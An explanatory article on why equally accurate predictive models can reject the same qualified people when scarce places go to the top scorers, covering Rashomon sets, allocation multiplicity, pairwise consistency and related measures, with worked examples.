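# Outcome homogenization in Rashomon sets: why equally accurate models can reject the same qualified people

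## Rashomon sets, scarce places and repeated rejection

Hospitals, employers and lenders use predictive models to help decide who receives something scarce, such as a place in a care programme or a job interview. For most of these tasks, a developer could build many different models that predict about equally well. Outcome homogenization occurs when such models, or the organisations that use them, give the same people the same result, especially when they repeatedly reject the same people.

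The hardest case to explain is a qualified person whom no model picks. Suppose a hospital has 200 places in a programme for high-risk patients, and its data team fits a thousand models, each nearly as accurate as the best one. A patient who needs the programme scores too low for a place under all thousand. Researchers working with healthcare data have found patients in this position. "Qualified" here means that the patient did later fall ill, or that the applicant would have done the job well, which nobody knows when the choice is made.

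Some qualified people will miss out whenever there are too few places. If 300 patients need the programme and there are 200 places, at least 100 of them go without, whichever model the hospital uses. One might still expect a thousand different models to reject different patients.

### Scores, loss and the set of good models

A predictive model is a rule that turns a person's recorded information (age, past diagnoses, work history) into a numerical score, often an estimated probability. Developers fit the rule to past cases whose outcomes they know. The loss measures how badly the rule's output matches those outcomes. In its simplest form, it is the share of people the model gets wrong, so 20 mistakes in 100 cases give a loss of 0.20. To fit a model, developers search a family of rules, such as all linear scoring formulas, for the one with the lowest loss.

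The winner is rarely far ahead of the field. Write H for the family, L(h) for the loss of a model h on the data, and h* for the model with the lowest loss. For a small tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is at most the best model's loss plus ε:

R(ε) = { h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε }

If the best model is wrong about 20% of people and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model in the family that is wrong about 21% or fewer. A tolerance above zero makes sense because a model that is slightly worse on past data may perform better in use. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) make this point in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, where they argue against ruling out competing models over tiny differences in training error. Developers also care about more than loss. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, widen the definition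 to models that perform similarly on every measure the developer has chosen.

The statistician Leo Breiman, in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people report the same facts to a court but tell very different stories. His main example was a regression limited to five of 30 available variables, which can be chosen in about 140,000 ways. Many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the lowest error. He wrote out three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. In another trial, he ran a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. Breiman was concerned about explanation, because if equally good equations rely on different variables, an analyst cannot justify using just one of them to say which variables matter.

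### When good models disagree about a person

Two decades later, researchers had shifted their attention from the variables to the people. Marx and his co-authors coined the term predictive multiplicity for cases where nearly equally accurate models make different predictions for the same person. They illustrate it with 100 people in four groups of 25, sorted by two yes-or-no features. People with exactly one of the features have a positive outcome, and people with both or neither have a negative one. The best a linear rule can do is get one group wrong, and there are four ways to do that, one for each group. All four rules are 75% accurate, any two of them disagree about 50 people, and each person is misjudged by only one of them.

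The best-known figures from real data come from records on COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Marx and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to a dataset of 5,380 such records, and the best was wrong 32.7% of the time. Among all linear classifiers within one percentage point of that error rate, one reversed the best classifier's prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one classifier in the set reversed the prediction. Across eight recidivism datasets, this last figure ranged from 4% to 53%.

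These numbers are the most disagreement that a deliberate search can find. The same researchers also fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings, which is closer to ordinary practice, and compared the good ones. The 17% fell to 7% and the 44% to 10%. The variety found in a Rashomon set therefore depends heavily on the search method, and a developer who only adjusts the usual settings will see only part of it.

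The more recent *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found a good deal of agreement in a study of RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo used data on about 17,500 releases to build 78 simple scoring formulas with similar accuracy and similarly small gaps in error rates between demographic groups. They tested the formulas on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019. Two formulas drawn at random gave a randomly chosen person the same prediction 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78, even though the weights the formulas put on particular features varied widely. The formulas disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

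When two models make different yes-or-no predictions for someone, exactly one of them is wrong. Agreement is therefore lowest when the models' mistakes are spread evenly over people, as in the example of the four groups, and it rises as more of the mistakes fall on the same people. Under Singh and Castillo's worst-case formula, 78 models that are each wrong about a third of the people could agree as little as 55% of the time. The Catalan models agreed far more often than their own worst case because their errors largely overlapped.

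The results of the two studies are closer than 44% and 91% make them look. The Catalan figure comparable to the 44% is about 30%, the share of people in that test who received at least one dissenting prediction. The Catalan pool was also narrower because every formula had to let progress in rehabilitation lower the risk score. Singh and Castillo suggest that such requirements may have removed some of the disagreement. A high rate of agreement is reassuring for most people, but it is bad for someone the models misjudge, because the models' errors overlap and switching to another model will probably not help.

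### A fixed number of places

Both recidivism studies use a fixed pass mark, so each person's label depends on their own score, and a prison service can call any number of people low-risk. A hospital with 200 places or a firm with ten vacancies can accept only that many people. Such organizations usually use the top-k rule, which ranks the n candidates by score and gives the k places to the k highest.

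When a fixed number of places go to the highest scorers, a person's result depends on who else applies. A score of 0.70 clears a pass mark of 0.50 whoever else is in the pool, but if there are ten places, it earns one only if fewer than ten candidates score higher. The person ranked eleventh is rejected even if they score a thousandth of a point below the tenth, and they are rejected again every time anyone runs the same model on the same candidates.

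Only the order of the scores matters when places go to the top k people. Halving every score would leave the same people in the top k, though many of them might drop below a fixed pass mark. Conversely, models that make identical decisions under a pass mark can fill scarce places differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes two classifiers that make the same yes-or-no prediction for everybody, although one puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%. If places go to the highest scores and enough other people score between those two values, the gap determines whether this person gets one. Agreement rates from pass-mark studies therefore cannot simply be used as agreement rates for who gets a place.

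### Monoculture, homogenization and systemic rejection

Three terms in this literature are easy to confuse. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. The word comes from farming, where a single crop can fail everywhere at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without a failure like this. When all firms adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each firm on its own.

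*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for the extent to which particular individuals or groups get negative outcomes from all decision-makers. The paper treats monoculture, in which decision-makers share tools, as a possible cause, and tests the hypothesis that sharing components such as training data makes outcomes more alike. On standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably increased homogenization, generally more for individuals than for groups. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results that depended on the method of adaptation.

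Systemic rejection is the extreme case, in which every model or decision-maker under consideration rejects the same person. Some of it happens by chance. If three employers each independently reject half of all applicants, one applicant in eight will be rejected by all three. A rate higher than chance would produce is a sign of homogenization.

When several companies screen applicants with the same model, rejection by one "mechanically entails" rejection by the next, as *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) puts it. The link between monoculture and systemic rejection is looser when firms compete for the same people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers firms that share one ranking and take turns hiring the top-ranked candidate still available. A candidate the first firm passed over for someone ranked higher may be the second firm's first choice, because hired candidates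 leave the pool and those below them move up. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though probably not the same people. If every company instead applies the same cutoff to everyone who applies, one candidate's success does not move anyone else up.

Systemic rejection can also occur without a monoculture. A thousand models from a Rashomon set may differ in their variables, weights and scores and still all leave out the same patient.

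### The hope placed in different models

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, call predictive multiplicity a possible "natural bulwark" against monoculture. If all lenders use the same credit-scoring model, an applicant refused by one will be refused by the others. If each lender builds its own model, they may arrive at different members of the Rashomon set, even though they all care only about accuracy. An applicant refused by one lender would then have a real chance at another. On this view, the variety arises without any lender having to give up accuracy or coordinate with a competitor.

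The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman want to produce the variety on purpose. They hold that exclusion from a whole sector of opportunity is a moral problem in a way that one employer's mistake is not. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), they imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom ten, from Alice to Juan, are the most qualified. One classifier recommends all ten except Juan, and another recommends all except Alice. Each makes one mistake, so an employer has no reason of its own to prefer either. A third, slightly less accurate, misses Bob and Carmelita. If every company uses the first classifier, Juan never gets an interview. If the companies draw at random from all three for each decision, all ten people have a chance, and the employers lose little or nothing.

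Creel and Hellman suspect that algorithms from rival companies will favour the same applicants if the companies train them on the same or similar data. Ganesh and colleagues add that developers often adopt popular models and default settings out of convenience, which makes their products behave alike. Both warnings concern which models companies will end up with, but a separate difficulty remains even if companies draw freely from the entire Rashomon set.

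In the story of Alice and Juan, every qualified applicant is on at least one list. Suppose now that there are nine models and only eight places. The first model leaves out Alice and Juan, the second Bob and Juan, the third Carmelita and Juan, and so on down to Indira and Juan. All nine models are equally accurate, and no two select the same eight people. If an employer picks a model at random, Juan has no chance of being selected, while each of the other nine applicants has an eight in nine chance.

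## How many different selections are equally good

There are 45 ways to fill eight places from the ten qualified applicants, and Juan gets a place in 36 of them. He always misses out because the nine models happen to produce the other nine selections, not because of the shortage of places or the models' accuracy.

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison on a larger scale in *Allocation Multiplicity*. They count all the selections that would have done as well as a given model's and compare them with the selections that near-equal models produce. They use "allocation multiplicity" to mean that many equally good selections exist. This is always true to some degree when there are more qualified people than places, because even someone who knew exactly who was qualified could choose among several perfect selections.

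### Counting the allocations

An allocation is a choice of which k of the n candidates get a place. Of the n candidates, n′ are actually qualified, and k′ of those are selected. The qualification rate is n′/n and the selection rate is k/n. The utility of an allocation is k′/k, the share of places that go to qualified people, also called precision.

In the paper's small case, there are ten candidates, six of them qualified, and five places. The reference allocation, meaning the one that sets the standard for the others, selects four qualified people and one unqualified person, so its utility is 0.8. Any other allocation that selects four qualified people is an equal-utility allocation. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six qualified people and four ways to choose one of the four unqualified people, which makes 15 × 4 = 60 allocations. In general, with C(a, b) for the number of ways to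 choose b things from a, the count is

C(n′, k′) × C(n − n′, k − k′)

The number of equally good selections grows very quickly. If 50 of 100 candidates are qualified and 21 of the 25 places go to qualified people, there are about 6.7 × 10^13 ways to choose the 21 and 230,300 ways to choose the other four. Multiplying these gives about 1.6 × 10^19 selections, which Jain and colleagues round to 2 × 10^19. A developer who fits a thousand models and applies the top-k rule to each will find at most a thousand of these selections. Even so, only about one in 16,000 of the ways to pick 25 people from the 100 includes exactly 21 qualified people.

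The paper's definition is slightly broader than its formula, though the difference does not affect the argument. The definition admits every allocation with at least the reference's utility, while the formula counts only those that match it exactly. In the small case, six allocations have higher utility because they select five qualified people, so the definition covers 66 allocations and the formula gives 60. In the larger case, the better allocations would add about 12%.

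A more serious worry is that utility may be too crude a measure. Giving a place to someone unqualified may cost much less, or much more, than leaving out someone qualified, and k′/k makes no allowance for that. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that it does not need to when the number of places is fixed. Let each wasted place cost c and each missed qualified person cost 1 − c. An allocation wastes k − k′ places and misses n′ − k′ qualified people, so its total cost is

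c(k − k′) + (1 − c)(n′ − k′) = ck + (1 − c)n′ − k′

If the pool and the number of places are fixed, only k′ depends on who gets in. Two allocations with the same utility therefore have the same cost for any c.

The calculation assumes that all qualified people matter equally. Suppose one patient would die without the programme and another would spend a night in hospital. Two allocations that differ only in which of these patients gets the place have the same utility in this calculation, but few doctors would call them equally good.

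### Each person's chance of a place

Suppose someone could draw one allocation at random from the equal-utility set, with every allocation equally likely. In the small case, each qualified person appears in 40 of the 60 allocations and each unqualified person in 15. Every equal-utility allocation gives k′ places to qualified people, and the draw treats all n′ of them alike, so the general probabilities are:

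- k′/n′ for a qualified person
- (k − k′)/(n − n′) for an unqualified person

If utility is below 1, at least one place goes to an unqualified person, so every unqualified person has a chance of being selected in the draw. Every qualified person also has a chance, as long as the reference selects at least one qualified person. If utility is exactly 1, only qualified people can be selected, and each of them has a chance.

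With 1,000 people, 320 of them qualified, and 250 places, 219 of which go to qualified people, the probability of selection is 219/320 = 0.684 for a qualified person and 31/680 = 0.046 for an unqualified person. A given qualified person therefore has about a 32% chance of missing out in one draw, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing out in all of ten independent draws.

The chances are lower where prediction is harder. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) used records of unemployed people in Switzerland, 44% of whom stayed out of work for at least a year. They imagined a support programme for this group, with places for a quarter of everyone in the data. When places went to the people with the highest scores, the average utility across three kinds of model was 63.3%. Applying the two formulas to these rates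 gives a long-term unemployed person a 36% chance of a place in a uniform draw, and anyone else a 16% chance. Ten draws would miss a given long-term unemployed person about 1% of the time, far more often than in the previous case but still rarely.

Ten draws achieve this mainly because they spread the places over different people, and much less because there are so many equal-utility allocations. In the small case, two allocations are enough to include all six qualified people. One selects the first four, the other selects the last four, and each fills its fifth place with someone unqualified. But nine allocations can all leave out the same person, as the nine without Juan do. Having many distinct selections in a Rashomon set therefore does not ensure that they are spread over different people.

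### Low loss does not guarantee a good selection

The Rashomon set contains models with low loss, while the equal-utility set contains allocations with a given utility. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In one example, there are ten places and 100 applicants, 30 of whom are qualified. An applicant who scores above 0.5 is predicted to be qualified.

Model A scores all 30 qualified applicants and ten unqualified ones above 0.5, and it ranks the ten unqualified applicants highest. It misclassifies ten people, so its loss is 0.10, but all ten places go to unqualified applicants, so its utility is zero. Model B scores the same 40 people above 0.5 but ranks the ten unqualified applicants last among them. Its loss is also 0.10, and its utility is 1. Model C scores only ten people above 0.5, all of them qualified. It misclassifies the other 20 qualified applicants, so its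 loss is 0.20, but its utility is also 1.

If 0.10 is the lowest loss available and the tolerance is 0.01, the Rashomon set includes A and excludes C. An employer who searched only within the set would see C's selection only if another model in the set produced it, even though C fills the places as well as B does.

The example is extreme, and some loss functions would penalise A for being most confident about the people it misjudges. But even those loss functions would not guarantee any particular utility. When many candidates have almost the same score, changing each score by a thousandth hardly affects the loss but can change who is in the top ten.

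Measures of ranking quality have a similar weakness. Studies that predict survival times often report the C-index, roughly the share of pairs of people that a model puts in the right order. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 candidates perfectly, except that it places the worst candidate first. It gets 99.8% of pairs right, but if there is only one place, the worst candidate gets it. *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (2026) concludes that aggregate measures such as the C-index fail to guarantee any meaningful utility when there is a single item to give away. The paper does prove a guarantee for normalized discounted cumulative gain, which gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. If a model scores at least α on the version of this measure that counts only first place, giving the item to the top-ranked candidate achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible utility.

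Unlike loss, utility also depends on the number of places. In the hospital data that Jain and colleagues studied, a loss near 0.28 corresponded to a utility of 0.88 with 250 places and 0.60 with 500. Much of a drop like this can occur because there are more places than qualified patients. If 320 of 1,000 patients are qualified, no selection of 500 can have a utility above 0.64. Developers also compare models on training or validation data, and a model that does well on those data may perform differently on the people it later ranks.

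An earlier paper, *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023), studied multiplicity with limited places by keeping the usual definition of the Rashomon set and applying the top-k rule to the models in it. It calls a person "flippable" if at least one of these models reverses the best model's decision. If the best model rejects someone who is not flippable, every model in the set rejects them. This can happen to a qualified person who appears in most of the equal-utility allocations.

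Watson-Daniels and colleagues also compared models that predict different targets. An employer hiring salespeople, for example, could predict annual sales or how well an applicant will work with others, and a model built to predict one might predict the other badly. In a healthcare dataset, they found that changing the target could change who was selected considerably more than switching between near-optimal models for the same target. This suggests that many defensible selections lie outside the Rashomon set a developer gets by fixing one target and minimising its loss. The experiment does not show that all these selections have equal utility, because who counts as qualified depends on the target.

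### A benchmark available only in hindsight

The main objection to the equal-utility set is that no decision-maker can use it. A hospital would have to know which patients are qualified to tell which allocations belong to the set, and it learns that only after filling the places.

Jain, Creel and Wilson distinguish utility from expected utility. Utility, also called realized utility, is k′/k, which a decision-maker can calculate only once the outcomes are known. Expected utility is the average chance of being qualified among the people selected. If the decision-maker knew each person's chance, selecting the k people with the highest chances would maximise expected utility.

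Two selections can turn out equally good even if one was the better choice beforehand. Suppose an employer has one place to fill, and one candidate has a 70% chance of being qualified while another, independently, has a 60% chance. Choosing the second gives a worse result only if the first is qualified and the second is not, which happens 28% of the time. In the other 72% of cases, the second is at least as good a choice, but an employer who wanted the best result would still choose the first, who is more likely to be qualified.

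In the case with 1,000 people, a hospital that drew 250 names at random would select about 80 qualified people on average, far fewer than the 219 in the reference allocation. To draw from the equal-utility set, matching the reference every time while giving each qualified person a 68% chance, it would need much more information about who is qualified than its models provide. A hospital that could make such draws could also do better than the reference allocation. It could make ten of them, count how often each name came up and give the places to the 250 most frequent names, almost certainly all of them qualified.

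American discrimination law has a similar problem with hindsight. A plaintiff can win by presenting an alternative procedure that serves the firm equally well and affects different groups less unequally. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas show that if no two applicants are identical, some decision rule will have perfect accuracy on one dataset and no disparity between groups on another. The rule can pick out the qualified people in the first dataset and select everyone in the second, but nobody would want to use it on new applicants. They therefore propose judging an alternative by how well it can reasonably be expected to perform in future, rather than by its results on existing data alone.

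Laufer and colleagues also describe a firm that tests two models, finds no relevant difference between them, and deploys one. Later data suggest that the other would have been less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues argue that these data are a poor basis for deciding whether the firm did wrong, since it had no way to tell the models apart. The data can still help improve the firm's future decisions, although Laufer and colleagues admit that using them this way may leave a firm liable for effects it could not have foreseen.

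The same reasoning applies to a qualified patient whom every model rejects. If the reference selected any qualified people, then in hindsight there is always an equal-utility allocation that includes the patient. But the hospital may have had no practical way to find it, and sometimes no model could have found it from the available data. In a standard census dataset for predicting high and low incomes, Jain, Creel and Wilson report that 95% of people have the same recorded features as someone in the opposite income class. A model that uses only these features must give identical records the same score, even when one person is qualified and the other is not.

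Jain and colleagues reply that the benchmark is a way to evaluate data and methods, and that it gives decision-makers a reason to gather more information. It is sound for that purpose. If a qualified patient appears in 68% of the equal-utility allocations but in none of those recovered from a thousand models, the shortage of places cannot fully explain the patient's exclusion, and something in the data, the models or the selection rule must also be contributing. Researchers can use the same comparison to judge whether the models' pairwise consistency, the chance that two of their allocations treat a person alike, is higher than equal utility requires.

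The benchmark cannot distinguish between these causes, however. A gap between the models' selections and the equal-utility set could mean that the developer searched too narrow a family of models, or that the records contain nothing that would identify the patient. Building other models could fix the first problem, but the second requires new information. Judging whether a hospital chose badly with what it had would require comparing its selection with others of similar expected utility.

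The benchmark is not always available afterwards either. Employers usually learn how well the people they hired did, but nothing about the people they rejected, a problem researchers call selective labels. Suppose a firm fills 25 jobs from 100 applicants and later finds that 21 of the new employees do well. It knows that its utility was 0.84, but its records don't show how many of the rejected applicants were qualified. If none were, there were about 1.5 million equal-utility allocations, all of which would have selected the same 21 qualified people. If 29 were, there were about 1.6 × 10^19 such allocations, and a uniform draw from them would have given every qualified applicant a 42% chance of a place.

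Testing a model only on accepted applicants does not solve this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that tests of credit-scoring algorithms on approved borrowers gave a misleading picture of their accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between cases in which a rejected person's outcome exists but is hidden and cases in which an outcome occurs only if the person is accepted. For example, someone who never receives a loan neither repays it nor defaults. An analyst can use predicted outcomes for rejected people, but then the count of qualified people depends on another model.

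Hospital records can be more complete, because a patient left out of a care programme may still come back for treatment. But they also have gaps, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that when the outcome is a final diagnosis, it is available only for patients who were tested.

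## Measuring how often two models treat a person alike

Pairwise consistency measures the similarity of allocations in a set of any size. It is the probability that two allocations drawn at random from the set give a person the same outcome, averaged over people.

### From one person to an average

Suppose a share p of the allocations in a set select a particular patient. In two independent draws, both allocations select the patient with probability p², and both leave the patient out with probability (1 − p)². The patient's consistency is the sum:

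p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

Consistency equals 1 if every allocation selects the patient or if none does. Its lowest value is 0.5, when exactly half the allocations select the patient. A consistency of 0.7 means that about 82% of the allocations make the same decision about the patient, and 0.9 means that about 95% do.

Averaging over all n people gives the pairwise consistency of the set. When every allocation fills k places, two allocations that share m names treat 2(k − m) people differently, because each has k − m names that the other lacks. If m is the average overlap, pairwise consistency is therefore 1 − 2(k − m)/n. With 1,000 patients and 250 places, a value of 0.95 means that two lists share 225 of their 250 names on average.

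Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, introduced the same quantity under the name self-consistency, and Jain and colleagues adopted it for allocations. Cooper and colleagues wanted to know how far a person's prediction depends on which cases happen to be in the training data. They resampled the data many times, fitted a model to each resample and counted the predictions. If B₁ of B models predict yes and B₀ predict no, the estimate of a person's self-consistency is

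1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Here the two draws always pick different models. Ten models that split seven to three give 1 − 42/90 = 0.53, while the earlier formula with p = 0.7 gives 0.58, because it allows the same model to be drawn twice, which always counts as agreement. The difference is very small when there are many models. A thousand evenly split models give 0.4995 instead of 0.5.

When Cooper and colleagues fitted 101 random forests (models that combine many decision trees) to the COMPAS records, about half the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 0.5, so their predictions were effectively random. In a census dataset on incomes, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women. These figures are based on a fixed cut-off, so they do not apply to selection for a limited number of places. They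 also include every model the training procedure produced, whether or not its loss was close to the best.

### The benchmark for equal utility

The formula makes it possible to calculate how consistent equally good allocations have to be. In the hospital case with 1,000 people, 320 of them qualified, and 250 places, a uniform draw from the equal-utility set selects each qualified person with probability 0.684 and each unqualified person with probability 0.046. Their consistencies are:

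- 0.684² + 0.316² ≈ 0.57 for a qualified person
- 0.046² + 0.954² ≈ 0.91 for an unqualified person

The average over everyone is (320 × 0.57 + 680 × 0.91)/1,000 ≈ 0.80, the figure Jain and colleagues report for the hospital data at these rates. They also varied the share of patients who are qualified and the share who get places. In all nine combinations, the same calculation gives a result within 0.01 of their published benchmark, which ranges from 0.60 to 0.88.

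The average of 0.80 mostly reflects unqualified people, because they make up 68% of the pool and nearly every allocation rejects them. A researcher mainly interested in qualified people can calculate consistency for them alone and compare it with a benchmark of 0.57.

The benchmark of 0.80 is also the lowest pairwise consistency possible for any set of allocations that selects 219 qualified people on average. Suppose one qualified person has a 90% chance of a place and another has a 50% chance. Giving both a 70% chance leaves the expected number of qualified people selected unchanged but lowers the pair's average consistency from 0.66 to 0.58. Consistency is therefore lowest when all qualified people have the same chance and all unqualified people have the same chance, as they do in the uniform draw.

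### The effect of scarcity

Even models that used no information about the applicants would agree about most of them if places were scarce enough. If two models each select ten of 100 applicants, they select at most 20 different people between them, so they have at least 80 rejections in common.

To find the floor, write s for the selection rate k/n. Every allocation selects k people, so p averages s across the pool. If Var(p) is the variance of p from person to person, then

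pairwise consistency = s² + (1 − s)² + 2Var(p)

Variance cannot be negative, so the average cannot fall below s² + (1 − s)². It reaches that value when everyone has the same chance, as in a lottery open to the whole pool. The floor is 0.82 when 10% of candidates get places, 0.625 at 25% and 0.50 at 50%. (An estimate from a few models can dip below it. Two lists of 250 with no names in common score 0.5.)

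Raw values at different selection rates are therefore not comparable. A consistency of 0.85 is close to the minimum if one candidate in ten gets a place but far above it if half of them do. One correction is to measure how far a value has moved from the floor towards 1:

(pairwise consistency − floor) / (1 − floor)

After correction for chance, agreement between two models is 0 if they select by lottery among all candidates and 1 if their lists are identical. Raw agreement of 0.85 becomes 0.17 when the models select 10% of candidates and 0.70 when they select 50%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, makes the same kind of correction.

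But a lottery is a weak standard for a hospital that can predict who will fall ill, because accuracy also forces models to agree. At a selection rate of 25%, the floor is 0.625 for a lottery, 0.80 for allocations that give 219 of the 250 places to qualified patients, and 0.89 for allocations that give every place to a qualified patient, since these must all reject the same 680 unqualified people. The equal-utility benchmark can therefore replace the lottery in the formula. With the benchmark at 0.80, a raw value of 0.95 is 75% of the way from the benchmark to complete agreement, compared with 87% of the way from the lottery.

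### People the average can hide

Neither the raw value nor the rescaled one determines how many people never get a place. Two collections of allocations, each with 1,000 people and 250 places, illustrate the problem:

- Collection A always selects the same 200 people, fills the other 50 places at random from a group of 100, and never selects the remaining 700.
- Collection B always selects the same 225 people and fills the other 25 places at random from the remaining 775, each of whom has a 3.2% chance.

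Collections A and B each have 1,000 people, 250 places and a pairwise consistency of about 0.95. In Collection A, 900 people always get the same outcome and the other 100 have a consistency of 0.5. In Collection B, 225 people always get the same outcome and the other 775 have a consistency of 0.94. Collection A permanently excludes 700 people, while Collection B excludes nobody in the long run. Other collections with the same number of places and the same consistency could permanently exclude anywhere from zero to about 720 people.

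The two collections can also have the same utility. Suppose the 320 qualified people in Collection A include all 200 who always get a place and 38 of the 100 who sometimes do. Each allocation then selects 219 qualified people on average, and 82 qualified people never get a place. If 216 of the 225 regulars in Collection B are qualified, its allocations also select about 219 qualified people on average, but every qualified person has some chance of a place.

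The gap appears in real data too. In one part of the hospital experiment, 55% of patients were qualified, and pairwise consistency was 0.94 whether 10% or 50% of patients got places. Yet the share of qualified patients rejected by every model was 46% at the 10% rate and 4% at the 50% rate. Rescaling against the lottery would not have revealed this, because it gives 0.67 at the 10% rate and 0.88 at the 50% rate, which makes the outcomes at the 50% rate look more homogeneous even though far fewer qualified patients were shut out.

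This is because pairwise consistency compares only two allocations at a time. It fixes how many people two random allocations both reject, about 725 in either collection, but not how many people a larger number of allocations all reject. With ten allocations, that number is 700 in Collection A and about 558 in Collection B. With a hundred, it is still 700 in Collection A but falls to about 29 in Collection B. An applicant who can approach only ten employers may therefore gain little from a 3.2% chance with each.

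Pairwise consistency also does not depend on who is qualified. If every model selected the same 250 unqualified people, the value would be 1. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a procedure can be perfectly self-consistent and wrong. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, regard this as a more fundamental limitation than the loss of information from reducing scores to yes or no. They study systems that send doubtful predictions to a human expert. If a system uses disagreement between models to identify doubtful predictions, the expert will not see cases that all the models get wrong, such as a qualified patient whom every model rejects.

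*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It aims to control how often individually accurate models are wrong about the same person, which requires knowing the true outcome. Self-consistency can be calculated without that outcome, but it is less informative about harm to qualified people.

### Measures that look beyond pairs

Watson-Daniels and colleagues developed a measure called top-k ambiguity, which counts "flippable" people, whose selection depends on which model is used. One version is their share of all candidates. The other is the share of people selected by the best model who lose their place under at least one other model.

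Both versions fix the number of places, unlike the ordinary ambiguity measure for yes-or-no predictions, which can be high merely because some models select more people. If one model labels 200 patients high-risk and another labels 400, their labels must differ for at least 200 patients, even if both models rank everyone in the same order.

Applied to the two collections, with any one of the allocations as the reference, the measures give very different pictures:

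| Measure | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise consistency | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Top-k ambiguity among all candidates | 10% | 77.5% |
| Top-k ambiguity among selected people | 20% | 10% |
| People whom ten random allocations all reject | 700 | about 558 |
| People whom no allocation selects | 700 | 0 |

Collection B looks more varied than Collection A on one version of top-k ambiguity and less varied on the other. Its models all give 225 of their 250 places to the same people, but any of 775 other people might get one of the remaining 25. The version that covers all candidates is more useful for someone worried about permanent exclusion, but it counts a person selected by one model in a thousand the same as a person selected by half of them.

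Watson-Daniels and colleagues used healthcare data to measure the share of selected patients who would lose their place under at least one other near-optimal linear model for the same target. This share levelled off at just above 1% for models predicting chronic conditions and slightly above 2% for models predicting total costs. It was nearly 5% when they varied the weights on three different targets.

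For linear models, these researchers can sometimes prove that no model in the Rashomon set would select a particular person. Sampling can't prove this, because a person whom 0.3% of models select still has a 5% chance of being rejected by all of a thousand randomly sampled models. The proof relies on the fact that, if the loss is the total squared error, then after a standard rescaling of the features, the set contains all the weightings within a fixed distance of the best one. If the tolerance is ε and two people's rescaled features are a distance d apart, then switching from the best model to another in the set can't improve one person's score relative to the other's by more than √ε × d.

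Suppose ε is 0.01, a patient scores 0.5 under the best model, and 250 other patients, each within a distance of 2 of this patient, score at least 0.8. The patient can gain at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 on any of them, which is too little to close a gap of at least 0.3. If there are 250 places, every model in the set rejects this patient. When the bound does not settle a case, the researchers use an optimisation program to search for the best and worst ranks the person can get.

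*Rashomon capacity* is an information-theoretic measure of how much a person's scores vary from model to model. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, treat each model's output as a probability distribution over the possible classes. They find the central distribution closest to these outputs on average, measuring difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then weight the models to make the average difference from the centre as large as possible. If that difference is C bits, the capacity is 2^C. The capacity ranges from 1, when all models give the person the same score, to the number of classes, when each class has a model that predicts it with certainty.

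Two models that put a person's probability at 0.49 and 0.51 give a capacity very close to 1. If an analyst first turns these scores into yes-or-no predictions with a cut-off of 0.5, the capacity rises to 2, the maximum for two classes. Hsu and Calmon recommend reporting both figures. In another of their examples, three models in one set put the probability of a class at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, and two models in another set put it at 0.85 and 0.10. The capacities are about 1.01 and 1.37, so the smaller set has the larger spread.

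When places are limited, a capacity calculated from scores can mislead in either direction. A patient whose score varies between 0.05 and 0.30 has a capacity above 1 but never gets a place if the cut-off for the top k is always around 0.60. Another patient may score 0.60 under every model, and so have a capacity of exactly 1, yet get a place under some models and not others because other patients' scores change. A researcher could calculate capacity from the top-k outcomes instead, but it would then be 2 for anyone with mixed outcomes and 1 for everyone else, which is the same information as top-k ambiguity.

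Hsu and Calmon point out that samples from a Rashomon set underestimate multiplicity, because the missing models can only add variation. By the same reasoning, samples overestimate the number of people whom every model in the set rejects, since adding a model can lower that number but never raise it. Researchers who report that all models reject a certain share of qualified people should therefore state how many models they tried and how they found them.

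### Observed and expected rejection

The most direct measure of the harm is the share of qualified people whom every model rejects. By itself, however, it mixes homogenization with how often each model rejects qualified people. Bommasani and co-authors proposed dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the failures were independent:

homogenization = share of people whom all models fail / product of the models' failure rates

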